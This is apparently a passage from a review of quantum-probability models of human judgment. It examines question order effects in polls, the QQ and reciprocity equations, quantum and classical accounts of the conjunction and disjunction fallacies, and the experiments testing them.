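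A single poll is a weak test of the equality. With about 440 people in each order, as in the Clinton-Gore poll, the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, so a true difference of three or four points would usually go undetected. In the laboratory version of the hostility questions, a difference of 7.6 points still passes the test because only 224 people took part.

The main evidence therefore comes from a much larger collection of data. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, a 2014 paper by Wang, Solloway and colleagues, tested the equality on 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments. The national surveys had between 651 and 3,006 participants each, and the results strongly supported the equality. Busemeyer and Wang plot the surveys as points, with the order effect on "A yes, B no" along one axis and that on "A no, B yes" along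 the other. The equality requires every point to lie on a line through the origin with slope −1. The points lie close to this line, with a correlation of −0.82.

The equality has passed many tests, but over half of those in the collection concern two pairs of questions about American politics. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) lists 66 surveys from the Pew Research Center. Of these, 26 ask whether people approve of the president and whether they are satisfied with the way things are going in the country. Another 15 ask about Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. The list does not include the baseball poll.

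Evidence from outside opinion polls is mixed. The 2026 review *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* describes the equality as corroborated in attitude, perception and memory tasks. But Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, report that some data on aesthetic perception violate it. They conclude that projective measurements cannot describe those data, and they recommend a wider class of quantum measurements whose answers do not change the state by the Lüders rule. Models in that class can satisfy the equality or violate it, so a violation counts against projections combined with the Lüders rule but does not rule out other quantum models. However, a modeller who adopts the wider class gives up the prediction that made the survey results impressive.

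The equality also leaves the direction of an order effect open. Wang and Busemeyer write the change in Clinton's share of "yes" as

2 × p(Gore yes, then Clinton yes) − 2θ√(p(Clinton yes) × p(Gore yes)),

where the probabilities under the root are those for a question that comes first. The index θ is the inner product of the two states that a "yes" to Clinton and a "yes" to Gore would leave behind (or its real part, in a complex space). It measures how similar the two answers are. A small θ makes the change positive and a large one makes it negative, so the model can accommodate all four of Moore's kinds. The poll gives a θ of 0.84 whether one calculates it from Clinton's change or from Gore's, and the agreement between the two calculations is the QQ equality in another form. But θ comes from the same answers whose order effect it describes. It would have predicted little about the poll in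 advance.

### Classical models that satisfy the equality

Compatible questions satisfy the equality trivially, because when order has no effect, each row of the table is the same in both orders, and so is the sum of any two rows. Surveys without an order effect therefore fit every theory, and only surveys with an order effect can favour the quantum model. Even in those surveys, the equality is a single constraint. Four proportions that sum to 1 can change in three independent ways between orders, and the equality excludes one of them.

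Most classical models exclude less than that. Tull and Ozawa describe a person who is in one of two classical states, "yes" or "no", and answers each question according to the current state. Answering B then flips the state. Starting from "yes", this person answers "yes" to both questions if A comes first, but "yes" and then "no" if B comes first. The probability of different answers is 0 when A comes first and 1 when B does, which is the largest possible violation of the equality.

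Wang and Busemeyer make the same point about two classical models. A Bayesian model with a separate joint distribution for each order allows any order effect. In a Markov model, a person moves at random between states, and each move depends only on the present state. The first answer can still influence the second, but the transitions need not be symmetrical. Busemeyer and Wang add that traditional models of anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from their first answer and revise it, also fail on the 70 surveys. These arguments show that the equality does not follow from classical probability, but they leave open whether a reasonable classical model could satisfy it.

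Wang and colleagues challenged others to find a suitable classical account, and Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder replied in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* (2018) with a class of "repeat-choice" models. In the simplest version, everyone has settled opinions, but some people answer the second question by repeating their first answer.

This simple form fits the Clinton-Gore poll. Suppose that 47 per cent of people trust both men, 5 per cent only Clinton, 28 per cent only Gore and 20 per cent neither, and that one person in three repeats their first answer, whatever their opinions. With Clinton first, the share who say "yes" to both is two thirds of 0.47 plus one third of the 0.52 who trust Clinton, or 0.49. With Gore first, it is two thirds of 0.47 plus one third of the 0.75 who trust Gore, or 0.56. Gallup found 0.49 and 0.56, and the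 model's other six proportions are also within 0.013 of the poll's. Only people who do not repeat give different answers to the two questions, so their share is two thirds of 0.33, or 0.22, in both orders. The QQ equality therefore holds exactly, although the model uses no vectors. The model has four free numbers and the poll has six independent proportions, so a good fit was not guaranteed.

The hostility poll is harder to explain by repetition, which brings the two shares of "yes" closer together, because in this poll both rose by about ten points. The simple model also requires each combination of different answers to be equally common in both orders. The share who said that many whites dislike blacks but not the reverse was 0.017 when the question about whites came first and 0.138 when it came second. The opposite combination fell from 0.161 to 0.060, so the total of the two hardly changed.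 A classical model could reproduce this if people with differing opinions tended to say "no" first and "yes" second, whichever question came first. It is difficult to see why they would, and the quantum model has the advantage here because it implies a constant total without an extra assumption.

*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) cites another classical account, an argument by Costello and Watts that order effects result from classical probability with some noise. The equality requires only that question order not affect how many people give matching answers, so any model with that feature satisfies it. The survey results therefore support the projection model against classical models that fit order effects one at a time, but they do not rule out classical probability, because classical models with changing states can fit essentially any such data.

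Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*, asked 131 students to rate how effective twelve public service announcements were for themselves and for their friends, on a scale from 1 to 9. Students who rated for themselves first gave ratings for themselves that were on average 0.50 higher than those for their friends. When they rated for their friends first, the difference was 0.23. A quantum model fitted the full distribution of ratings clearly better than one particular Markov model with the same number of parameters. But it predicted differences of 0.11 and 0.08, so it missed nearly all of the order effect in the averages.

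### When each answer is a single line

Models that represent every answer by a line make much stronger predictions than the QQ equality. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call these models non-degenerate, and call a model degenerate if it represents some answers by planes or larger subspaces.

In a non-degenerate model, giving an answer puts a person's state on that answer's line, wherever the state was before. Let a and b be vectors of length 1 on the "yes" lines for A and B. The probability of "yes" to B after "yes" to A is then the squared size of the inner product of a and b. The probability of "yes" to A after "yes" to B is the same, because the size of an inner product does not depend on the order of the vectors. Physicists call this equality the law of reciprocity, and it holds for any answer to A paired with any answer to B. Classical conditional probabilities are equal in the two directions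 only if the two answers are equally probable or never occur together.

Each question has just two answers, so the probabilities after any given answer sum to 1. Hence

p(B yes | A yes) = 1 − p(B no | A yes)
= 1 − p(A yes | B no)
= p(A no | B no)
= p(B no | A no).

The second and fourth lines use reciprocity. Applying it once more to the left-hand side gives the Grand Reciprocity, or GR, equations:

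p(B yes | A yes) = p(A yes | B yes) = p(B no | A no) = p(A no | B no).

The other four conditional probabilities all equal 1 − cos²δ, where δ is the angle between the lines, so cos²δ determines all eight. The QQ equality follows because the probability of different answers is 1 − cos²δ in either order.

In the Clinton-Gore poll, with Clinton as A and Gore as B, the four numbers that should be equal are 0.92, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.89. The model with two pairs of lines in a plane therefore cannot fit this poll, even though it is used to illustrate it. Wang and Busemeyer's general model allows answers of any dimension, so it does not require the four numbers to be equal.

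Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the GR equations on the 70 surveys and two laboratory experiments. Four numbers allow six pairwise comparisons, and a data set failed if any comparison was significant at the 5 per cent level after a conservative correction for multiple comparisons. Sixty-five of the 72 data sets failed, and the median data set failed four of the six comparisons. The seven that passed tended to have small samples, and none of them showed a significant order effect. So where the non-degenerate model fits, a classical model with one joint distribution would fit equally well. The same three researchers later applied the GR and QQ tests to questions about Linda, in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*.

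Their argument that the GR equations still hold when averaged over people with different angles between their lines is weaker than they suggest, because it gives everyone's conditional probabilities equal weight. In a survey, the figure for "B yes after A yes" comes only from people who said "yes" to A. Suppose that half the respondents have cos²δ = 0.9 and say "yes" to A with probability 0.8, while the other half have cos²δ = 0.5 and say "yes" with probability 0.2. Each person obeys the GR equations, but the pooled probability of "yes" after "yes" is 0.82 and that of "no" after "no" is 0.58. The test is therefore stronger evidence against a single angle for the whole population than against one-dimensional answers in individuals. The QQ equality avoids this problem because it uses the joint probabilities of both answers, which can be averaged with equal weight.

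Such a mixed population is mathematically a degenerate model, in which each group's plane is a separate part of a larger space. Degenerate models need not satisfy the GR equations, because an answer represented by a subspace of more than one dimension doesn't fix the state that follows it. Suppose "yes" to A is a line at 45° to a plane that represents "yes" to B. A person who has said "yes" to A then says "yes" to B with probability 0.5. But after a "yes" to B, the person's state could be anywhere in the plane, including at right angles to the line for A, where the probability of "yes" to A is zero.

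Boyer-Kassem and colleagues are somewhat suspicious of this freedom. They want modellers to say what the extra dimensions stand for, as physicists do when they trace degeneracy to a symmetry that an experiment can break. If a plane combines two answers that are more elementary, more specific questions should separate them, and the answers to those questions should obey the GR equations. Nobody has identified such questions for the topics in the surveys. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues also suspect that degenerate models imply further constraints on the answers to two questions, but they leave finding them to later research.

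## How the quantum model produces the conjunction fallacy

In the polls on Clinton and Gore, people answered two questions aloud, one after the other. The 2011 model of Busemeyer and colleagues applies the mathematics of successive answers to a single judgement. In this model, someone judging how probable it is that Linda is a feminist and a bank teller considers the two descriptions in turn. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues describe this as answering two yes-no questions for oneself, "Is Linda a feminist?" and then "Is Linda a bank teller?".

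### The steps of the judgement

Reading the story about Linda puts a person in a state ψ. Let F be the projection onto the subspace for "feminist" and B the projection onto the subspace for "bank teller". By the Born rule, the judged probability of "bank teller" alone is the squared length of Bψ. Judging "feminist and bank teller" takes three steps:

1. The person starts with the likelier description, which is "feminist", and judges its probability as the squared length of Fψ.
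2. The person supposes that Linda is a feminist, and the state changes by the Lüders rule.
3. From this new state the person judges the probability of "bank teller", and multiplies it by the probability from the first step.

The result is the squared length of BFψ. The person commits the conjunction fallacy if this is greater than the squared length of Bψ.

Stated probabilities have no counterpart in physics, because particles don't make judgements. Busemeyer and colleagues leave open how people arrive at the number they state, though they suggest that the process may work like the sense of familiarity in models of memory. They also regard the squared length as a precise version of the resemblance that Tversky and Kahneman had in mind, because it measures how much of the person's belief about Linda a description captures. They assume that the person thinks back to the story before the next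 judgement and so returns to ψ.

The 2011 model gives one number per judgement, so it cannot predict how answers vary or how long they take. In *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (2025), Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues present a successor, the Quantum Sequential Sampler, which adds a process that turns the quantum probabilities into responses.

### The Linda calculation

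Tull and Ozawa work through a two-dimensional example from Busemeyer and Bruza's textbook. The "feminist" axis is at 0°, the "bank teller" axis is at 72°, and the "not a feminist" axis is at 90°. A vector of length 1 along the "bank teller" axis has coordinates (0.309, 0.951). The state is (0.987, −0.1564), about 9° below the "feminist" axis.

For "bank teller" alone, the inner product of the two vectors is

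0.987 × 0.309 − 0.1564 × 0.951 = 0.305 − 0.149 = 0.156,

and its square is 0.024. For the conjunction, the person first accepts "feminist" with probability 0.987² = 0.974, which moves the state to 0°, and then accepts "bank teller" with probability 0.309² = 0.0955. The product is 0.093, almost four times the probability of "bank teller" alone. (These numbers illustrate the model and are not averages of anyone's judgements.)

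The conjunction comes out more probable than "bank teller" alone because the state is 81° from the "bank teller" axis, so projecting it directly onto that axis loses nearly all its length. Projecting it first onto the "feminist" axis, 9° away, and then onto the "bank teller" axis, a further 72° away, loses less. Polarising filters show the same effect. Two crossed filters block light, but adding a third between them at an oblique angle lets some through.

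In psychological terms, people find it hard to imagine the Linda of the story as a bank teller. Once they think of her simply as a feminist, they no longer consider many details of the story, and they can imagine feminists in all sorts of jobs. Busemeyer and colleagues also give a three-dimensional example in which the state is at right angles to the line for the unlikely answer, so the direct probability of that answer is zero. The route through the other answer, however, has a probability of 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24.

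### Two paths and their interference

The state is the sum of a part in the feminist subspace and a part at right angles to it. If F′ = I − F is the projection for "not a feminist", then

Bψ = BFψ + BF′ψ.

"Bank teller" thus receives one contribution through "feminist" and one through "not a feminist". In the example these are 0.305 and −0.149, measured along the "bank teller" axis. Squaring their sum gives the two squares and a cross term:

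0.024 = 0.093 + 0.022 − 0.091.

The cross term, −0.091, is the interference. It is negative because the two contributions point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Busemeyer and colleagues describe this as a negative correlation between the features that fit a feminist bank teller and those that fit a bank teller who is not a feminist. When people judge "bank teller" directly, both paths contribute and partly cancel. When they judge the conjunction, they have already settled on "feminist", so only one path remains and there is no cancellation.

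Classically, the interference would be zero and "bank teller" would have a probability of 0.093 + 0.022 = 0.115, higher than that of the conjunction. The fallacy therefore requires negative interference larger in size than the 0.022 from the other path.

The fallacy depends on the sign of the interference. If the state were (0.987, 0.1564), "feminist" would still have a probability of 0.974 and the conjunction 0.093, but "bank teller" would rise to 0.206 and the fallacy would disappear. The quantum rules do not determine which state is right. They require only that the interference terms for "bank teller" and "not a bank teller" sum to zero, because the probabilities of the two answers must sum to 1 whether or not the feminism question is answered first. Busemeyer and colleagues choose the negative sign for "bank teller" because it makes it less likely that Linda is one. That is a reasonable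 way to fit the story, but it uses the low judgement that the interference is supposed to help explain.

In a real plane the two contributions either add or cancel as fully as their sizes allow. Complex numbers permit anything in between. Riccardo Franco used this freedom in a forerunner of the model, *The conjunction fallacy and interference effects* (2007). Experiments indicated a probability of 0.241 for "bank teller" and 0.439 for the conjunction, and Franco assumed 0.9 for "feminist". The path through "not a feminist" then contributes 0.05, and the equation becomes

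0.241 = 0.439 + 0.05 + 0.3 cos φ,

so cos φ = −0.83. The phase φ plays the part that the minus sign plays in the plane. Franco calculates it from the judgements themselves, so the good fit shows that the model can accommodate the fallacy but not that it would have predicted its size.

### What the model rules out

The second projection cannot lengthen Fψ, so the conjunction can never be more probable than the description the person considers first. If that is the likelier description, the conjunction can be more probable than the other description but not more probable than both. *Testing Quantum Models of Conjunction Fallacy on the World Wide Web* (2016) stresses that sequential measurements therefore cannot explain double conjunction fallacies, in which people rate the conjunction above each part.

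The fallacy therefore shrinks to zero as the two parts become equally likely, as Busemeyer and colleagues note. The geometry sets a tighter limit on the conjunction's probability. Let the state be at an angle α from the feminist subspace and a larger angle β from the bank-teller subspace. Projecting onto the feminist subspace turns the state through α, which leaves it at least β − α from the bank-teller subspace. The probability of the conjunction is therefore at most cos²α × cos²(β − α). In the worked example β − α is 72°, so the conjunction can have a probability of at most 0.093, given the probabilities of the two parts. Over all possible angles, the conjunction's probability can exceed that of its less likely part by at most 1/3, which happens when "feminist" has a probability of 2/3, "bank teller" 1/9 and the conjunction 4/9.

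The model produces no fallacy when the two questions are compatible, meaning that F and B commute. BFψ then lies in the feminist subspace and BF′ψ lies at right angles to it, so the interference is zero and "bank teller" is at least as probable as either path. The same reasoning applies to a statement and its negation, because their projections always commute. The model therefore gives "Linda is a feminist and not a feminist" a probability of zero, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give a positive number.

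The fallacy also requires that supposing that Linda is a feminist makes her *more* likely to be a bank teller. In the example, the probability rises from 0.024 to 0.0955. It can rise even though nothing about feminism suggests banking, because the Linda of the story is an even less likely bank teller than feminists in general.

Anyone who commits the fallacy in the way the model describes must also show an order effect. "Bank teller, and then feminist" is never more probable than "bank teller", because projecting Bψ onto the feminist subspace cannot lengthen it. So if "feminist, and then bank teller" is more probable than "bank teller", it must also be more probable than the reverse sequence. In the example, its probability is 0.093, and that of the reverse sequence is 0.002. Busemeyer and colleagues prove this for people who commit both the conjunction and the disjunction fallacy, but the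 conjunction fallacy alone is enough. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues later tested the prediction by asking people the two questions in both orders.

For three descriptions, the model again assumes that people consider them in order from most to least likely. Adding an unlikely description at the end can therefore never raise the probability, but adding a likely one before an unlikely one can, because it provides an intermediate step.

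### The disjunction fallacy

People who commit the disjunction fallacy judge "A or B" less probable than A. Busemeyer and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Morier and Borgida that found both this fallacy and the conjunction fallacy in judgements about Linda. Each average was based on 64 observations.

The model calculates the probability of "feminist or bank teller" as one minus the probability of "neither". To judge "neither", the person again starts with the more likely part, here "not a bank teller", and then considers "not a feminist". In the worked example, "not a bank teller" has a probability of 1 − 0.024 = 0.976. The axes for the two negative answers are also 72° apart, so the second step has a probability of 0.0955. The probability of "neither" is therefore 0.976 × 0.0955 = 0.093, and that of "feminist or bank teller" is 0.907, which is less than the 0.974 for "feminist" alone.

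| Statement about Linda | Worked example | Average judgement, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.974 | 0.83 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.907 | 0.60 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.093 | 0.36 |
| Bank teller | 0.024 | 0.26 |

One state and one angle produce both fallacies and put all four statements in the observed order. The disjunction fallacy has the same explanation as the conjunction fallacy, except that the unlikely answer a detour makes easier to reach is now "not a feminist". The model always gives "feminist" a higher probability than the conjunction. It also gives the disjunction a higher probability than the conjunction as long as "feminist and not a bank teller" is more probable than "neither", and the story about Linda makes it likely that this condition holds.

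A two-dimensional version of the model does not match the sizes of all the judgements. If each answer is a single line in the space, the averages for "feminist" and the conjunction imply that the second step has a probability of 0.36/0.83 = 0.43. "Neither" should then have a probability of 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32, and the disjunction 0.68 instead of the observed 0.60. Larger subspaces remove this constraint but, as usual, make the prediction less definite.

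### Which assumptions do the work

The model produces the fallacy only if the two questions are incompatible, as the calculation for commuting projections shows. It is plausible that people have rarely considered Linda's two descriptions together, but the model also needs this assumption in cases where it is harder to accept. People commit the fallacy about as often with unrelated statements, such as "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz for a hobby". Busemeyer and colleagues reply that nobody has experience of how these two facts go together, so these questions are incompatible too. In physics, however, questions about two separate systems always commute, even if nobody knows how their answers are related. A modeller who treats Linda and Bill as one system with incompatible questions therefore needs a psychological reason, because the quantum formalism does not provide one.

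The order of evaluation matters just as much. Tversky and Kahneman's statement put the unlikely part first. If people evaluated the parts in the order they read them, the conjunction in the example would have a probability of 0.002 and there would be no fallacy. Tull and Ozawa remark that the data should distinguish "bank teller and feminist" from "feminist and bank teller", since the model does.

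Busemeyer and colleagues give several reasons for the rule that people consider the likelier part first. That part matches the story better and so comes to mind sooner, and people tend to look first for what they expect to confirm. When one event causes the other, as when a higher cigarette tax reduces smoking among teenagers, the researchers expect people to start with the cause. The rule requires people to rank the two parts before they judge the conjunction, which seems easy for Linda. It also implies that the fallacy should be smaller if people have just judged "bank teller" on its own, because they may then start from that judgement. These assumptions are sensible, but they leave the modeller some choice about the order, and the direction of the prediction depends on it.

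In the model, "and" has to mean "and then", because neither assumption would help if it meant the intersection of two subspaces. Quantum theory gives the probability of a sequence, but it does not imply that people judge a sequence. Busemeyer and colleagues call the order of evaluation an additional postulate, and the sequential reading of "and" is another.

When F and B do not commute, the sequence "feminist, and then bank teller" is not an event in the projection lattice. In the example, (BF)² is 0.0955 × BF rather than BF, so BF is not a projection and no subspace corresponds to it. The probability of the sequence comes from the operator FBF, which in the example is 0.0955 × F. FBF is an effect, the kind of operator that appears in a POVM. Its probability never exceeds that of F, but in some states it exceeds that of B. The model therefore violates no theorem about measures on projections,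 because the conjunction it describes is not a projection.

On the sequential reading, classical models with changing states can also produce the fallacy. Tull and Ozawa point out that two judgements, one for "bank teller" and one for the conjunction, hardly constrain such a model. The quantum version is more restrictive because it ties the change of state to the geometry of the answers.

### Positive operators instead of sequences

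If the conjunction is an effect, one could look for a suitable effect directly, without assuming a sequence. Miyadera and Phillips (2012) do this in *A Quantum Probability-theoretic account of human judgment using Positive-Operator-Valued Measures*. They let any effect represent a statement and look for a rule that assigns an effect to "A and B" for every pair of effects A and B. The Nijmegen Quantum Logic Group's *Quantum effect logic in cognition* (2017) also replaces projections with effects and uses them to rework standard examples from the field.

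Miyadera and Phillips place four conditions on their rule besides requiring that the result be an effect:

- If one combines every answer to one question with every answer to another, the probabilities of all the combinations sum to 1.
- "A and A" is A, if A is a projection.
- "A and something trivially true" is A.
- The rule depends only on how A and B are related, so rotating both in the same way simply rotates the result.

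They do not require "A and B" to equal "B and A". Many rules meet these conditions. For two projections, the family that Miyadera and Phillips use as an example becomes

p × ABA + (1 − p) × BAB,

where p is a number from 0 to 1. This is a weighted average of the two sequences, as if the person started with A with probability p and with B otherwise.

In the worked example, p is 1/2 and the axes for the two statements are 45° apart. "Feminist" has a probability of 0.9 and "bank teller" 0.2. The conjunction has a probability of 0.45 when "feminist" is evaluated first and 0.10 when "bank teller" is first, and the average is 0.275. The table also shows the 2011 model's results for the same state and axes.

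| Statement | Positive operators, p = 1/2 | 2011 model |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.775 | 0.600 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.275 | 0.450 |
| Bank teller | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Both models produce both fallacies, but averaging the two orders makes them smaller. With equal weights (p = 1/2), a conjunction can be more probable than its less likely part by at most about 0.15, compared with one third in the 2011 model. Equal weights therefore cannot reproduce the gap of 0.20 in Franco's example, although giving more weight to the order that starts with "feminist" could. No weighting can produce a double conjunction fallacy, because neither order makes the conjunction more probable than its likelier part.

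The models also differ on the total probability of the four conjunctions of two statements and their negations. In the 2011 model, people may consider the statements in a different order for each conjunction, so the total need not be 1. Miyadera and Phillips give an example with axes 45° apart, where one statement has a probability of 0.93 and the other 0.75. The four conjunctions have probabilities of 0.47, 0.47, 0.375 and 0.125, for a total of 1.43. In their own model, the total is always 1. An experimenter could compare these predictions by asking people to judge the probabilities of all four conjunctions.

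In the 2011 model, exchanging the two parts of the phrase has no effect, because their likelihoods determine the order in which they are evaluated. With positive operators and a fixed p, however, exchanging them changes the judgement of incompatible statements unless p is 1/2 or the two sequences are equally probable.

Miyadera and Phillips count it as an advantage that their conjunction does not depend on the person's state. Nobody has to rank the two parts beforehand, and the rule still works when both are equally likely, a case the 2011 rule leaves undefined. It also extends easily to mixed states. If people differ in their beliefs, the average of their states determines the average judgement, whereas the 2011 model also requires knowing how many people start with each part. But Miyadera and Phillips's conditions do not determine p or explain why people would combine statements by this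 formula rather than another. The 2011 model at least describes a sequence of thoughts that a person could have.

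## Experimental tests of the conjunction account and its rivals

The 2011 model assumes that people judge a conjunction by silently answering two questions in turn. If they do, they should show an order effect when an experimenter asks those questions aloud. Their answers should also satisfy the QQ equality and, if the model represents each answer as a single line in its vector space, the stricter GR equations. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested all three predictions on students in Nice, Tours and Montpellier.

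### Asking the two questions aloud

They took four descriptions that had produced the conjunction fallacy in earlier studies. Each student read a description and answered two yes-no questions about it, in one order or the other:

- Linda: is she a feminist, and is she a bank teller?
- Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative and lifeless: is he an accountant, and does he play jazz for a hobby?
- Mr F., picked at random from a health survey: has he had a heart attack, and is he over 55?
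- K., a Russian woman: does she live in New York, and is she an interpreter?

In the first experiment, 496 students answered the questions about Mr F. and Bill on paper. In the second, 302 paid students answered all four pairs on a computer. In the third, 354 unpaid students answered only the Linda questions. The last two columns of the table show the share of students who gave different answers to the two questions. The QQ equality requires this share to be the same whichever question comes first.

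| Task | GR comparisons that failed, of six | Order effect established | Different answers, one order | Different answers, other order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr F., paper | 4 | Yes | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Bill, paper | 3 | No | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| K., paid | 4 | No | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Mr F., paid | 2 | No | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Bill, paid | 4 | No | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Linda, paid | 3 | No | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Linda, unpaid | 5 | Yes | 0.55 | 0.35 |

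The GR equations failed in all seven tasks, even after a strict correction for 42 comparisons. This counts against models like Franco's, in which every answer is a line, although the test again pools people who may have different angles between their lines. Proponents already regarded these as toy models. The other two predictions matter more because they hold in any number of dimensions.

After correction for testing seven tasks, the QQ equality failed only in the unpaid Linda task, where the two shares differ by 20 percentage points. Without the correction, it also fails for Linda in the paid version and for Bill on paper. In the unpaid task, 33 per cent of students called Linda a feminist when that question came first, but 56 per cent did when it followed the question about the bank. Nearly all of those asked about the bank first had just said that she was not a bank teller, and perhaps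 rejecting one description made them readier to accept the other. The equality requires any fall in the share answering "no" to both questions to be balanced by a rise in the share answering "yes" to both. Here the "no" share fell from 0.63 to 0.41, while the "yes" share rose only from 0.03 to 0.04.

A test that finds no order effect may have had too few participants to detect one. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that responses in the two orders differ by more than some margin and looks for evidence against it. With a margin of 10 percentage points, they concluded that the order effect was negligible for K. and for Mr F. in the paid version. Since both scenarios produce the conjunction fallacy, they rejected the quantum account of it, along with any other account that relies on an order effect between the two questions.

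This conclusion is weaker than it looks. The margin is arbitrary, as Boyer-Kassem and colleagues acknowledge. They justify it partly by the variation in results between similar tasks. With about 200 people in each order, the test would classify a difference below 5 points as negligible only about three times in four.

The calculation also seems to contain a mistake. The test requires the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie wholly within the margin. That interval should extend 1.645 standard errors either way, but the published formula appears to use 1.28, the 90th percentile of the normal distribution. With 1.645, the interval runs from −2 to 11 points for one question about K. and from −6 to 12 for one about Mr F. Both intervals extend beyond the margin, so neither task shows that the order effect is negligible.

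A more direct comparison using the same counts is less favourable to the model. To explain the fallacy, the model must make "yes" to the likelier description followed by "yes" to the less likely one more probable than "yes" to the less likely one when it comes first. In six of the seven tasks, that pair of answers was less common. In the unpaid Linda task, for example, 3 per cent of students said "yes" to both when the question about feminism came first, whereas 8 per cent called Linda a bank teller when that question came first. The exception is the paid Linda task, where the two figures are based on four students and two students, respectively.

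A defender can reply that answering "yes" to a question is different from judging a probability. Only about 1 per cent of the paid students called Linda a bank teller when asked that first, but people who have to give a number put the probability at around 0.25. Presumably many students gave their best guess, and someone who thinks there is one chance in four will guess "no". The students also never judged a conjunction, so nobody knows which of them would have committed the fallacy. This defence is fair, but it conflicts with the model, which uses the same squared length for the probability of a "yes" and for the number a person states. It also weakens the QQ equality as support for the model's account of probability judgements, because the survey evidence for the equality consists entirely of yes-no answers.

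### Confirmation instead of probability

The scenario about K. comes from a rival account that Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo published in 2013. They propose that people commit the fallacy because they respond to how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis rather than to how probable the hypothesis is. In *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory* (2015), Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues describe this account and defend the quantum model against it.

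Suppose we already know that Linda is a bank teller. Her story confirms that she is a feminist if hearing it raises the probability that she is one:

P(feminist | bank teller and story) > P(feminist | bank teller).

On Tentori's account, people are drawn to "feminist and bank teller" because Linda's story raises the probability that she is a feminist. A high probability alone is not enough. In the original problem, "feminist" is both probable and confirmed by the story, so explanations based on probability and on confirmation predict the same result. Their predictions differ if "feminist" is replaced with "owns black shoes". Linda very probably owns a pair, since almost every woman does, but her story doesn't make this more probable. If the effect depends on confirmation, few people should judge "bank teller who owns black shoes" more probable than "bank teller".

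The experiments follow the same plan. Each sets a confirmed addition against a more probable one:

| What people know | First hypothesis | Confirmed addition | More probable addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian woman | Lives in New York | Is an interpreter | Is not an interpreter |
| A person with a degree in violin | Climbs mountains | Gives music lessons | Owns an umbrella |
| No story | Is American | Is overweight | Owns an umbrella |

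In the last case, the first hypothesis is itself the evidence, since the Italian students thought Americans were more likely than others to be overweight. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people chose the conjunction with the confirmed addition more often, even though they rated the other addition as more probable. This is a serious problem for any theory in which a probable addition is enough to produce the fallacy.

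Tentori and Crupi argued that the quantum model is such a theory. Busemeyer and colleagues replied that the argument applies only to two-dimensional models, in which any two different yes-no questions are incompatible, including those about Linda's shoes and her job. In a four-dimensional model, the question about her shoes can be compatible with the question about her job while the question about feminism is not.

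Their example has one axis for each combination of owning black shoes (or not) and being a bank teller (or not). After the story, the state has these coordinates:

- black shoes and bank teller: 0.239
- black shoes and not a bank teller: 0.956
- no black shoes and bank teller: 0.120
- neither: 0.120

By the Born rule, "bank teller" has a probability of 0.239² + 0.120² = 0.07, and "bank teller with black shoes" has a probability of 0.239² = 0.06, so this conjunction produces no fallacy. "Feminist" is a line in the plane of the first two axes, at 54° to the first, and has a probability of 0.84 in Linda's state. Once the state is projected onto that line, "bank teller" has a probability of cos²54° = 0.35. The probability of the conjunction is therefore 0.84 × 0.35 = 0.29, about four times that of "bank teller" alone. Yet if we first learn that Linda is a bank teller, black shoes are much more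 probable (0.80) than feminism (0.28), so the model can produce the pattern that was supposed to refute it.

Busemeyer and colleagues give similar calculations for the other examples, so the model is consistent with the results. This is a weak test, though, because one can choose the state, the rotation and which questions are compatible. They describe their parameters as "somewhat arbitrary", and some of the resulting numbers are strange. In the model, a mountain climber with a degree in violin has a probability of only 0.09 of giving music lessons. Every feminist is certain to own black shoes, because the line for "feminist" lies inside the subspace for black shoes. Tentori and colleagues reported average ratings of probability and confirmation and the frequency of the fallacy, but not the other judgements that the model describes, so nobody can check the sizes it predicts for them.

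The confirmation account and the quantum model make different predictions for when people judge "bank teller" before the conjunction. The quantum model predicts fewer fallacies, because people may then begin evaluating the conjunction with "bank teller". The confirmation account predicts that the fallacy will appear, because "feminist" is added to something people already have in mind. Stephanie Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues compared the two orders in 2003. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, the fallacy occurred only when the conjunction came first.

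That result favours the quantum model over this rival, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. People who have just estimated the probability of "bank teller" may notice that "feminist bank teller" cannot be more probable. Also, the order effect here is between a conjunction and one of its parts, whereas the French students answered questions about the two parts.

The other evidence Busemeyer and colleagues offer has the same weakness. Several studies found that conjunction errors become much rarer when experimenters present the events in a two-way table or as nested sets. On the quantum account, the display helps people form a joint representation, which makes the questions compatible. But the display also shows people that one group contains the other, which could explain the drop in errors without quantum probability.

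The confirmation account is narrower than its competitors, and Huang and colleagues note that it is hard to extend to disjunctions and conditional probabilities. Other theories still have to explain its experimental finding that people can make more conjunction errors when the same unlikely hypothesis is paired with a less probable addition.

### Classical probability with noise

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts keep classical probability and put the errors down to faulty counting. To judge how probable A is, a person recalls or imagines a number of cases, counts those in which A holds, and divides by the total. Each case has a chance d of being miscounted, where d is below 0.5. A case therefore counts as A either because it is A and the person reads it correctly, or because it is not A and the person misreads it. If P is the true proportion, the average estimate is

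(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

Although the errors are random, they systematically pull estimates towards 0.5. With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.14 for a true probability of 0.05 and 0.86 for a true probability of 0.95.

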